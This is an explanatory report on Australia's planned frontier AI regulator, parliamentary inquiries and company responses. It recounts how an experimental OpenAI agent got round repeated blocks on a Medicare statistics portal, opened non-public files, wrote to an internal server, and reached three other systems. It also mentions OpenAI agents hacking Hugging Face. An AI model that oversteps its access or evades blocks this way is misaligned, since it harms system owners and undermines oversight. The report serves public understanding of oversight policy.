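# Reactions to Australia's November 2026 plan for an AI safety regulator

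## The June breach and the plan announced on 10 November 2026

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would impose six safety and security obligations on frontier AI companies by law and set up a regulator to enforce them. Frontier AI companies are those that develop the most capable AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT. The plan followed an incident in June, when an OpenAI agent got into a government website that holds statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by taking actions on computers, such as opening websites and running code.

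The government has never claimed that the incident did much damage, and much of the argument about the plan starts from that point. Civil-liberties critics, including the website Reclaim The Net, argue that the government has turned a small incident into a pretext for surveillance and censorship. People also disagree about whether the incident justifies a new regulator and what the criminal offences under consideration would cover. These disputes depend on what the agent did, who knew about it and when, and how much of the plan the government has settled.

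### The June breach

On 18 June 2026 OpenAI's research team gave an internal model a question about public spending on medicines. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's account, says the question concerned per-person government spending on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. OpenAI used this experimental model for internal training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of its public products.

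The task led the agent to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal, a public website run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare payments. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the fullest official account of what happened next to reporters in New York on 24 September. According to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the agent was repeatedly blocked, tried other ways of getting the information, and so gained unauthorised access to parts of the portal. It opened both public and non-public files. Services Australia also advised that the agent had written files to an internal server. Writing to a server is more serious than reading from it, since a program that can write may, depending on its permissions, be able to change data or leave code behind. Albanese said that investigators were still looking into it.

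According to OpenAI, nobody told the agent to break in, and the model took actions that the company had not authorised. When an AI system acts against its developer's intentions, its behaviour is called misaligned. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* for its review of the breach also uses this term, describing a non-public OpenAI model "undertaking mis-aligned activity during an internet research task". Ministers have usually preferred blunter words, such as "rogue" and "infiltrated".

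OpenAI became aware of the breach in August, according to a Guardian report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), an article on a news site that tracks misbehaving AI agents. That account gives the month but no day. The later dates are firmer because they come from Albanese. OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. On 15 September Services Australia passed the notice to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate, which is the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency. The responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, heard at the end of that week and Albanese at the weekend. He made the breach public on 24 September. (The Guardian report puts OpenAI's notice in mid-September, which fits the date on which the cyber security centre heard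 better than the date of the email.)

Twelve weeks therefore passed between the breach and the notice. If OpenAI found out in August, it took at least six weeks to notice the breach and then between ten days and just under six weeks to report it. A legal duty to report incidents promptly could have shortened only the reporting delay. Detecting the breach sooner would have required better monitoring of the company's own experiments. The government then took two weeks to tell the public, and for five of those days the email had not reached the agency responsible for cyber security.

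Albanese objected to the delay and to the way OpenAI gave notice, and said he had told its chief executive, Sam Altman, so directly. The email was five paragraphs long, according to Bot Mutiny, which also cites a Guardian report that OpenAI had used AI to help write it. The company apologised on 29 September for the breach and its slow response.

The official account of what the agent obtained has changed little. In September Albanese said the portal held non-sensitive data and statistics on matters such as Medicare spending. He said no personal information was believed to have been accessed and there was no evidence of a broader compromise of the Services Australia network. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached medical records. By 10 November Albanese was somewhat firmer, telling reporters there was a "clear indication" that the agent had taken nothing involving people's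 personal details. He called the incident minor in terms of personal privacy. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), reported that the information taken from the portal had since become public, but did not say who released it.

The breach extended beyond the Medicare portal, the only system Albanese named in September, when he said a forensic investigation would establish which other government systems the agent had affected. By November the government was referring to "websites" in the plural, and the Guardian, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, reported that the agent had accessed three other systems in June, bringing the total to four. The finding that personal information was safe has held up so far.

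### The Australian AI Standards before the breach became public

The government had promised AI legislation before it knew about the June breach. In July 2026, Albanese, Tim Ayres (the industry minister) and Andrew Charlton (the assistant minister for the digital economy) announced in *AI in Australia's interests* a set of Australian Standards for AI that Parliament would pass into law. The government also set up an Office of AI on 15 July to design and legislate the new standard, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* page.

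Most of the July announcement concerned data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. Operators of large ones would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, cut their consumption when the grid needed it, and use water efficiently. The other main promise, to artists and journalists, was that no company should train AI on Australian creative work without the artist's control. The announcement mentioned safety as one of several requirements that the standards would make easier to check, and in a promise to publish a list of consumer safety priorities. That list, from the Attorney-General's Department, covered privacy law, workplaces, consumer protection and a Digital Duty of Care, a separate measure on harms to users of online services.

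The November plan added security obligations for frontier AI companies, a duty to report incidents and an AI safety regulator, none of which were in the July announcement. On 24 September, Albanese said that insights from the breach would inform the standards legislation and called the incident a clear illustration of why Australia needed standards.

This order of events partly supports both sides in the later argument over whether the breach was a pretext. The government had announced an AI law two months before OpenAI's email arrived, so it did not invent the law in response to the breach. But the provisions that critics object to were not in the law as first announced, and appeared only after the breach was public. Officials may already have been working on rules for frontier models, since the government had recently established an AI Safety Institute, but the July documents do not show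 this.

### The six obligations and the regulator

The November plan would add six obligations to the Australian AI Standards. They would apply to all frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia.

1. Companies would have to maintain security controls at every stage of a model's development and deployment. This wording takes in models that a company is still training or testing, as OpenAI was in June, and not just those it sells to the public.
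2. They would have to identify and manage the serious risks that their models pose.
3. They would have to notify the government rapidly of incidents. The duty would extend to misaligned behaviour.
4. They would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, so that the government need not rely on a company's own tests. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, described independent assessment as crucial to making AI more secure while leaving room for innovation.
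5. They would have to maintain and publish safety and security frameworks. These are documents in which a company explains how it looks for dangerous capabilities in its models and what it will do when it finds them.
6. They would have to respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes. The detailed requirements could therefore shift after Parliament has passed the law.

The first and third relate most directly to the June breach. An experimental agent with weaker safeguards had open access to the internet, and the government learned of the breach twelve weeks later. The others are less closely related. Independent evaluation might have revealed the model's tendency to work around blocks, but only if evaluators had been given access to the model, which the company used only internally.

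The new AI safety regulator would handle enforcement. Albanese said it would be able to impose significant penalties, including financial ones, on companies that failed to comply. According to White's report for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, the regulator would work with the AI Safety Institute, which would supply technical oversight. Marles also spoke of closer collaboration with the existing cyber security agencies. The regulator would be separate from the eSafety Commissioner, which has been Australia's online safety regulator since 2015 and now enforces the ban on social media accounts for children under 16.

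Press accounts differ on how firm the six obligations are. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports Albanese as saying that the standards will require companies to meet them, whereas the Guardian, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, wrote that the government would consider them. Xinhua's version is closer to how ministers spoke on the day of the announcement. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cyber security, said that mandatory reporting would ensure that reports of rogue AI came "immediately".

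### The Rapid Review

Some of the confusion arises because the government released the Rapid Review's list of recommendations on 10 November, the same day as its plan for obligations and a regulator. Albanese had announced this inquiry on 24 September, when he disclosed the breach. Albanese's own department ran it, working with Services Australia, the AI Safety Institute, the Office of AI, the Australian Signals Directorate and the National Cyber Security Coordinator.

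The review was not a forensic investigation of the agent. Its terms of reference, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, asked whether Australia's laws, governance and information-sharing were fit for preparing for and responding to a cyber incident involving AI. They set out five areas for recommendations:

- reporting requirements, including what should count as a reportable incident;
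- roles, responsibilities and escalation within the government;
- what AI firms must tell the government, and how they should cooperate during an incident;
- whether existing offences, penalties and enforcement powers are enough to deter such incidents;
- how to strengthen the government's own networks.

Two of the five are about the government's own conduct, which is reasonable given the state of the portal and the route the email took. Without waiting for the review, the government ordered departments in late September to urgently check the security of outdated computer systems, as CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported.

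The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It published them but withheld the report and the findings behind them, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the response is proportionate.

Recommendation 3 is that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. Recommendation 4 is that it explore protections for AI developers and others who disclose incidents or near misses, so that companies are more willing to speak up. These protections would be modelled on Australia's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what agencies may do with information that a company volunteers about a cyber attack. This approach relies more on reassurance than compulsion, though a reporting scheme could well use both.

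Under Recommendation 8, the Attorney-General's Department would consider changes to the criminal law, including an offence for AI developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models.

Other measures in the plan concern the government's defences. EconoTimes lists AI training for agency staff, stronger baseline cyber security and fewer government systems open to anyone on the internet. Reducing the number of open systems would help against human attackers as much as against AI agents.

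The remaining proposals that have drawn coverage are about expertise and planning. Under these, the AI Safety Institute would consider what capacity it needs for technical research and model evaluation. The government would encourage frontier AI companies to bring research, training and safety work to Australia, which is slightly at odds with the threat of penalties but consistent with the July announcement's emphasis on investment. The agencies responsible for national crisis plans would work out how AI could affect the hazards those plans cover, and report by the end of 2026.

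By accepting recommendation 3, the government agreed only to "consider" mandatory reporting, and EconoTimes is right that the published review creates no new duty. The headline of The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), which carries a Reuters report from the same day, is consistent with this because the commitment to mandatory notification is in the plan for six obligations, not in the review. The government has made no such commitment on the criminal law, where it has agreed only to look at options.

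### What the government has not specified

The six obligations are still at the level of headings, and some of the missing details will decide how much the law does.

One question is who the plan applies to. ABC News reports that government documents define its scope as the most advanced models that present technology can produce. That conveys the idea but would be hard to apply in court. A statute would normally need a test that companies can check themselves against, such as the amount of computing used to train a model or its performance on certain tasks. Any fixed test will also become outdated quickly, which the sixth obligation, on updated rules, may be partly meant to address.

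The reporting deadline is also undecided. Ministers and documents have used the words "rapid", "time-bound" and "immediately", without giving a number of hours or days. It also matters when the period starts. In the June case, a deadline counted from the breach would probably have expired before OpenAI knew there was anything to report. A deadline counted from discovery would reward a company for not looking hard for breaches, unless the security obligation forced it to look.

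The threshold for an incident is another problem. Taken literally, misaligned behaviour includes anything a model does that its developer did not intend, which must happen constantly with experimental models. A duty to report all of it would overwhelm the regulator with trivial reports, but limiting the duty to serious harm might have missed the June breach, since the government itself calls the privacy consequences minor. When a reporter asked Albanese whether the incident would have broken the proposed laws, he did not answer directly.

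The government has also not given the size of the penalties. It has not said where in government the regulator will sit, which affects its independence and how it will divide the work with the AI Safety Institute and the cyber security agencies. It is also a little unclear who will receive incident reports. According to most accounts they will go to the government, while White says they will go to the regulator.

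Much of this will have to wait for the bill. In July, Albanese and colleagues expected the standards to become law in early 2027. The November reports are more cautious. Reuters says only that the government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Parliament would then have to pass it, so it could become law well after early 2027. Meanwhile, Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, to which Albanese referred the breach in September, is holding its own inquiry.

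## Support for the plan, and calls for wider rules

In support of the plan, ministers argue that Australians will get the full benefit of AI only if they trust it, and that companies spending large sums to make models more capable should also fund safeguards. They add that Australia will have more say over the technology if it acts early than if it waits for other countries to set the rules.

Some evidence supports the point about trust. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* quotes research by ADP, a payroll company, which found that 44% of Australian workers use AI several times a week but only 13% expect it to have a positive effect on their job responsibilities over the coming year. But the figures concern jobs rather than safety, and they also suggest that people will adopt AI without much faith in it. The government would probably have a stronger case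 if it argued that a serious accident could lead uneasy users to refuse AI.

In a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July, Albanese compared AI with social media to argue for acting early. He asked his audience to imagine that the world had put limits on social media a decade ago, when it first grasped the risks, and said that governments now had that choice with AI. *Stop the Stitch Up*, a petition by the campaign group GetUp for what it calls a genuine parliamentary inquiry into AI, quotes the passage. The comparison is a natural one for his government, which banned social media accounts for under-16s long after teenagers had started using the platforms. But legislators who act early know less about the harms they are trying to prevent.

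In SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026), Albanese claims only that Australia is the first country to bring issues such as energy, copyright, education and labour rights into a single national framework for AI. Australia would be following others on frontier safety, which the government added in November. The European Union and California already require developers of the most capable models to manage serious risks and report serious incidents.

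Albanese also presented regulation as a way to attract investment. Several AI companies want to build data centres in Australia, and he argued that clear standards would bring them faster approvals and make it simpler to show that they comply. If he is right, Australia has some bargaining power, because it can withhold something the companies want. Much of the argument in Parliament has been about whether the government is using that power or giving it away.

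### The parliamentary inquiry's October letter

Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence has backed much of what the government now proposes. The committee was the idea of the Coalition, the conservative opposition alliance led by the Liberal Party, which said in the Liberal Party's *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* that it was pleased the government had taken up its initiative. Both houses appointed the committee on 20 August 2026, three weeks before OpenAI told the government about the June breach. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the committee's remit included productivity, skills, copyright, deepfakes and national security.

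The committee did not wait for its final report to respond to the breach. On 12 October it sent Albanese a letter of early advice, more than six pages long. The breach, it wrote, had demonstrated the need for robust safeguards on Australian data. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) lists its main security recommendations:

- the government should place independent experts inside leading AI companies, who would report safety findings and incidents;
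- security agencies should get early access to new models, as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia;
- the government should immediately review the protections on its own data;
- Parliament should have a continuing inquiry to monitor AI and review new regulation quickly.

Two of the six obligations that the government announced four weeks later, on incident notification and independent evaluation, pursue the same aims as the first recommendation. The committee's method was more intrusive, however. An expert stationed inside OpenAI might have heard about the June experiment while it was going on, or soon afterwards. An outside evaluator who tests models only before their release would probably have missed it. The obvious difficulty with the committee's version is that most of the leading companies are American, and an Australian law that put observers in their offices would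 be hard to enforce without their consent. (OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting, which is an easier thing to agree to.)

The plan only partly overlaps with the committee's advice. None of the plan's six obligations directly matches the condition that security agencies get early access. The committee framed that condition as applying only to companies that chose to train models in Australia, whereas the obligations would cover any frontier company that wants to operate there. Press accounts of the letter also don't mention a regulator or published safety frameworks.

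Committee members dispute how independent the advice was. David Pocock, an independent senator on the committee, said the prime minister's office had checked and annotated a copy of the letter before the committee sent it. The news agency AAP reported in The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) that it had seen the notes. A senior adviser had made several suggestions and written "fine" beside some of the content. Pocock said he was increasingly concerned that the committee was serving a political purpose. Its Labor chair, Jo Briskey, and its Liberal co-chair, Jonno Duniam, insisted that it was working independently, and Briskey said members had reached consensus on the letter even though some disagreed with the overall approach.

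The mark-ups are good evidence that the prime minister's office reviewed the draft, but they do not establish that the review changed any recommendation. They still make it harder to treat the letter as fully independent support for a plan that office was helping to prepare.

### The final report and the parties

The committee delivered its final report, with more than 40 recommendations, a few days before its 30 November deadline. It backed an AI safety regulator, noting that Albanese had announced one on 10 November, and repeated its call for a dedicated parliamentary committee to monitor AI. Because the government had already decided to create the regulator, the committee's support matters more for the votes it may bring. Labor has no majority in the Senate, so the legislation will need votes from the Coalition or from the smaller parties and independents.

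The Coalition has shifted somewhat since 2024, when its senators on an earlier Senate inquiry dissented from a proposal for a broad AI law. McGrath and Reynolds, in *Dissenting report*, called the governance of AI one of the century's greatest policy challenges, but insisted that any framework should protect security, intellectual property and democratic institutions without hindering the opportunities AI offers. A regulator that covers a handful of frontier companies is easier to reconcile with that position than a law for the whole economy. The Coalition's members of the 2026 committee have not committed their party to voting for a bill that does not yet exist, and they could easily object to its penalties or cost.

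Most of the final report is about other things. According to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*, the committee supported building data centres and training frontier models in Australia. It wanted some computing capacity reserved for domestic use and conditions placed on companies that train models there. It also recommended a new way of paying Australian creators when companies train AI on their work, with penalties for companies that do not comply. Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026) reports that the music industry still opposed any change in the law, even though the change is meant to get musicians paid. The industry is presumably worried that musicians would receive a fee but lose the right to refuse the use of their work.

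Pocock wrote a 69-page dissent. CPA's *Pocock* (2026), an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper, reports his view that the major parties' "bipartisan approach" puts foreign AI companies ahead of Australians. He said the majority had been silent on some matters of fundamental concern to the public and too weak on others. His proposals include:

- a 5% levy on data centre revenue;
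- a pause on all data centre approvals until strict rules are in place, including a ban on gas as a primary power source;
- no change to copyright law without full public consultation and the consent of most rights holders.

Pocock wants stricter safeguards than the major parties have offered, so none of this is an argument against the regulator. He accuses both parties of not taking the risks of AI seriously, but his main disagreement with them is about bargaining power. Labor and the Coalition expect that hosting the companies will give Australia leverage over them. Pocock calls this unrealistic and thinks that a country in a hurry for investment will concede too much to get it. The November plan partly tests this, since it combines penalties with an invitation to invest, but nobody can tell which side is right until the government publishes the penalties and the conditions.

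The committee's recommendations on workers' concerns were milder. It heard evidence from unions and industry, including that staff often experience AI as something management imposes on them. It recommended that the government encourage employers to consult workers before introducing AI tools. It also asked the government to work with unions and industry so that workers as well as businesses benefit from productivity gains. Encouragement is weaker than a legal duty, and weaker than what the 2024 Senate inquiry had recommended. The Parliament of Australia's *Final report* from that inquiry said that any definition of high-risk AI should clearly include AI that affects people's rights at work, and that work health and safety law should extend to the risks AI poses there. The six obligations do not deal with employers.

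### The guardrails the government dropped

The earlier Senate inquiry took place when the government seemed to be heading for a much broader law. The senators mainly recommended dedicated, economy-wide legislation for high-risk uses of AI, according to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*. They wanted it to cover general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT.

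The government was consulting on something similar in 2024, when it proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. These would have placed basic duties of fairness, accountability and transparency on AI providers and on "deployers", the organisations that put AI to use. According to a July 2026 article by Henry Fraser, a legal academic at the Queensland University of Technology, the proposal followed two and a half years of consultation and expert advice, during which the government found that existing laws were inadequate for the risks. Ed Husic, then the industry minister, drove the work. Tim Ayres replaced him in May 2025, and Fraser writes that the government later abandoned the guardrails with almost no explanation. It also spent 15 months and $200,000 setting up an expert body to advise it on AI, then scrapped it in February 2026.

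The National AI Plan of December 2025 replaced the guardrails. It focused on investment and building Australia's AI capability, and for protection it relied on existing laws being adaptable. It did not explain why the government no longer thought those laws inadequate. The plan provided for the AI Safety Institute, but with a budget of $29.9 million over four years, or about $7.5 million a year. Fraser considers this far too little for the range of work the government expects of it.

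People worried about advanced AI were no happier than those worried about fairness. In August 2025 the campaign group Australians for AI Safety published a survey in which experts rated the government's measures against five threats from general-purpose AI (*As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps*, 2025). The measures were rated inadequate against unauthorised actions by AI agents by 80% of the experts. A campaign group's survey is not a neutral poll, but this one identified the type of problem that occurred on the Medicare portal ten months later. For misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the figure was 86%. Regulating frontier companies may help less with open-weight models, since a developer has little control over a model once people have copies.

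The government did not reply to the 2024 Senate inquiry until April 2026. Hunter Jay, director of the Sydney AI Safety Space, objected in *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report* that the government was ignoring the physical dangers of advanced AI and moving far too slowly to keep up with the field. He hoped, however, that the AI Safety Institute would improve matters.

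With the November plan, the government has returned to binding rules specific to AI, less than a year after giving them up. Baker McKenzie had already described the July announcements as a significant shift. The reversal is only partial, because the guardrails would have applied to organisations using AI in high-risk settings across the economy, whereas the six obligations apply only to frontier companies. Those who had warned about rogue agents and advanced AI have got much of what they wanted, but those who had asked for protection from unfair automated decisions have so far got very little.

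### The criticism that the plan is too narrow

If an employer bought software that ranks job applicants, and the vendor had built it on an OpenAI model, the plan would give OpenAI duties about security and serious risks but give none to the vendor or the employer. If a police force used a facial recognition system from a specialist firm, there might be no frontier company involved at all. The best-known Australian case of harm from an automated system, the Robodebt scheme, did not need modern AI. The government used crude automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients, many of whom did not owe it. A regulator for frontier companies would have had no power to stop the scheme.

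Fraser made a similar criticism before the November plan existed, about the July list of consumer safety priorities, which also promised a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies. He thought most of the items were old promises that the government had neglected for months or years, and that they fit poorly under the heading of AI safety. For example, a royal commission had recommended in July 2023 that automated decisions in government be regulated, and the Attorney-General had committed to consult on further privacy reform in 2024.

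Other academics were more welcoming in July. In Scimex's *Expert Reaction*, Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of computational intelligence at the Australian Catholic University, called the new Office of AI and a single national framework a vital step. She said fragmented regulation had left local industry very uncertain. Fraser also wanted coherence, but doubted that the office would provide it because the government had not made the office's role, resources or powers clear.

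The Australian Human Rights Commission, a public body, also addressed the earlier policy in its *Australian Human Rights Assessment 2026 Fact Sheets* (2026), criticising the National AI Plan for moving away from mandatory guardrails. It asked for legally binding, risk-based guardrails and properly resourced oversight. It also proposed an AI commissioner, a role it thought the AI Safety Institute might partly fill.

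The November plan can fairly be measured against what Fraser and the commission asked for, although neither was judging the plan itself. Fraser wanted the AI Safety Institute to have more money, more independence and stronger powers to hold both providers and deployers to account. The new regulator would have strong powers over a few providers and none over deployers. If the government funds it well, it would give the commission some of the oversight it asked for, but the commission was concerned with human rights across high-risk uses, which are outside the regulator's scope.

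The narrow scope has a reasonable defence. Only a few companies build frontier models, they know the most about them, and a fault in one model can affect every business that uses it. Regulating only these companies would also spare thousands of small firms the cost of compliance. For other uses of AI, such as in hiring and welfare, the government can say that discrimination and consumer law already apply whatever software an organisation uses, and that the July priorities will fill the gaps. But the government's own consultation on the guardrails found existing law inadequate, and most of the July priorities were already late. Even if the government delivers all of them, the framework for automated decisions would cover only federal agencies, while state forces do most of Australia's policing.

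Fraser saw the digital duty of care as one possible bright spot because a general duty to prevent foreseeable harm could apply to many uses of AI. The government promised the duty in late 2024 and is pursuing it in a separate bill. That bill may matter more than the new regulator to people who want protection from everyday uses of AI.

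## How OpenAI, Anthropic and business groups responded

The companies that the plan would regulate have said little about it in public. OpenAI has said a good deal about the June breach, but almost all of it before Australia proposed the regulator on 10 November. News coverage can make these earlier statements look like reactions to the plan. For example, an Associated Press story about the regulator, carried by ABC News, includes OpenAI's September apology.

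### OpenAI's apology and the Australian task force

OpenAI apologised in a post, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September in the United States. The company called the breach a new kind of cyber incident and offered to work with Australia on practical ways for developers and governments to identify, disclose and respond to such behaviour by AI, whether malicious or unintentional. The offer did not amount to support for a law.

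OpenAI also promised an Australian-based task force drawing on local expertise, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The company would help pay for government work with credits from a $1 billion fund for protecting essential services, which it had previously used mainly in the United States. The credits are presumably for OpenAI's own products, in which case the company would be making amends partly by supplying the government with more of its technology. Albanese described the company as "constructive and open".

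The same report said the government would probably introduce mandatory reporting of rogue AI agents. A week later, OpenAI told Parliament that it would support such a requirement.

### The hearing on 6 October

White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, both declined to send executives to a Senate hearing on 1 October because of the short notice. That hearing never took place. Five days later, both companies gave evidence in Sydney to the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. Sam Altman declined to appear, and OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon.

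Kwon began by apologising again, then described OpenAI's changes. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, lists immediate notice to anyone affected by a breach, regular updates after that, and extra monitoring while new models are in training. Xinhua adds that the monitoring lets staff stop the training if a model uses the internet improperly. OpenAI was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches. It had found the Australian breaches only because it was reviewing training incidents after its agents hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets.

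Committee members asked why OpenAI had sent its notice to a public mailbox. Kwon replied that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. He said that, with hindsight, they should have gone directly to government officials, and that OpenAI had learnt "that it is better to inform, even with partial information".

Kwon said OpenAI would support tighter safety regulation by Australia and other countries, including mandatory reporting of breaches. Neither Pearlman nor Xinhua mentions any conditions. But Kwon supported only the general idea, without specifying a deadline or definition, and Xinhua describes his support as covering "similar incidents". That is narrower than the duty the government announced in November, which would cover misaligned behaviour even if a model had not broken into anything. Kwon also said that making the technology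 safe would take a collective effort by like-minded countries and organisations. This may suggest that OpenAI would prefer common international rules, though he did not make his support depend on them.

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that the company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites by its models. If it had found any, he said, it would have told the government "within a matter of days or sooner". Pearlman took this as a dig at OpenAI. He does not report Orr as saying whether the law should require the same of everyone. But Orr's statement is useful to anyone drafting the law, because Anthropic could hardly object to a deadline of several days from discovery after telling Parliament it would meet one voluntarily.

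### What the companies have said about the plan itself

OpenAI responded to the November announcement without committing to support or oppose the regulator. A spokesperson said the company would work with the government on drafting the legislation and was examining the recommendations and proposed safety measures, according to an Australian Financial Review report cited in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026). The company was also still doing its own assessment of the breach.

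OpenAI has clearly endorsed only one of the six obligations in principle, incident notification, and it did so five weeks before the government announced the plan. The obligation on security controls would presumably require precautions like OpenAI's new monitoring, but describing that monitoring does not commit the company to accepting a regulator's fines for lapses. OpenAI does not appear to have taken a position on the Australian duties to manage risks, allow independent evaluation, publish safety frameworks or comply with updated rules. Kwon's general support for tighter regulation might cover all of these duties or none. The duty to comply with updated rules is the hardest to endorse in advance because nobody knows what those rules will say.

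Even less is known about Anthropic's position. On the record so far, the company has neither endorsed nor opposed any of the six obligations. Orr's evidence is relevant to incident notification but predates the plan, and the accounts of the announcement by So, ABC News and The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) include no reaction from Anthropic.

The two companies have also said little about criminal law. According to Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026), the Rapid Review's suggestions include punishing "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and creating a failure-to-prevent offence. OpenAI says it is examining the recommendations, which include these two. Companies rarely welcome criminal liability, so a promise to cooperate on drafting may be hardest to keep on this issue.

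### Technology suppliers and trade associations

Businesses that would not have to comply have responded more favourably. *Australia to legislate safety rules for frontier AI* (Sugue, 2026) reports favourable reactions from executives at the business software maker SAP, the cyber security company Fortinet and the IT services firm Logicalis. None of the three is known for developing frontier models, so they would get any benefits of the rules without the direct costs of complying.

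Angela Colantuono, who runs SAP in Australia and New Zealand, welcomed the plan but said Australia must be clear about which AI it is regulating. She thinks the debate over frontier models has drawn attention away from the AI that businesses and government agencies already use, where she expects the framework to have the most practical impact. Her expectation is hard to reconcile with the plan, which places duties only on frontier companies. The framework could still affect that AI indirectly if customers start asking all their suppliers for the same assurances.

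Fortinet's chief information security officer in Australia, Cornelius Mare, said that security controls, independent evaluation and rapid notification would give organisations a clearer baseline for trusting the AI they adopt. He advised them not to wait for the legislation, and to treat each AI agent like any other user of their network, with a named owner, the least access it needs and continuous monitoring. The advice is sensible, though security companies such as Fortinet sell what he recommends. Lisa Fortey of Logicalis likewise told businesses to proceed with their own safeguards.

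Nicole Henry, Fortinet's head of government affairs, said mandatory notification could provide earlier warning, but that no single institution would have all the information. She said the regulator would have to work closely with the AI Safety Institute, the Australian Signals Directorate, other regulators and industry to act on a warning. OpenAI's email moved slowly through the government, which supports her point, and a legal duty on companies would not have fixed that delay.

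Google, Microsoft and Meta do not appear in Sugue's article, in So's or in the agency reports of the announcement. Nor do the Business Council of Australia (which represents large employers), the two main technology associations (the Tech Council of Australia and the Australian Information Industry Association) or any group representing start-ups. They may have commented elsewhere, and they will have more to respond to once there is a bill. For now there is no basis for saying that Australian business as a whole supports or opposes the plan.

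### How the obligations compare with California's and the EU's

Albanese said on 10 November that Australia was "a first mover in this space". The companies already face similar rules in two larger markets. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could fine companies from August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply, but Meta refused to sign.

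| Australia's proposed obligation | California (SB 53) | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls | Large developers must set out how they secure unreleased models against theft | Developers must protect the model and the hardware it runs on |
| Risk management | Large developers must assess catastrophic risks, including those from internal use | Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks |
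| Incident notification | 15 days for a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; the code sets limits of 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Independent evaluation | Voluntary, but large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators | The code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions; the EU's AI Office can also evaluate models |
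| Published safety frameworks | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Developers that sign the code give theirs to the AI Office and publish a summary where necessary |
| Updated rules | A state agency recommends changes each year | The Commission can change the thresholds |

The broad requirements on the Australian list would mostly be familiar to OpenAI and Anthropic, which both already publish safety frameworks. The details are likely to differ, especially the definition of an incident. California's definition mostly requires a death, an injury or a heightened risk of catastrophe. The June breach does not seem to have involved any of these, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report it in California. The European code covers serious cyber security breaches, with a limit of five days to report them after a company learns that its model was involved. But lawyers could dispute whether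 a break-in at a statistics portal was serious, and the European rules concern models that companies put on the European market, whereas the model in the June breach was an internal experiment. An Australian duty to report misaligned behaviour could go further than the Californian or European rules.

The overseas reports also go to officials in California and Brussels. Australia would still benefit from copying the European rules word for word, because companies would have to report to the Australian government.

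Independent evaluation would be a bigger change from California's rules than from Europe's. Marles said the AI Safety Institute would do the testing in Australia (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). The EU's AI Office already has a similar power to test models, but it would be new for companies to face it from a country of Australia's size.

The two existing regimes rely on financial penalties. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and the EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither makes it a crime for a developer to fail to prevent harm by its model. Albanese is wrong to call Australia a first mover on frontier safety rules in general. Australia could fairly claim to be one if it created such a crime, and he did repeat the phrase when discussing changes to the criminal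 law.

### Cost, delay and investment

The usual business objections to a law like this are that it costs too much, duplicates other rules, delays products and drives away investment. OpenAI and Anthropic have not publicly pressed any of these objections to the six obligations, but some company probably will when the government publishes a bill.

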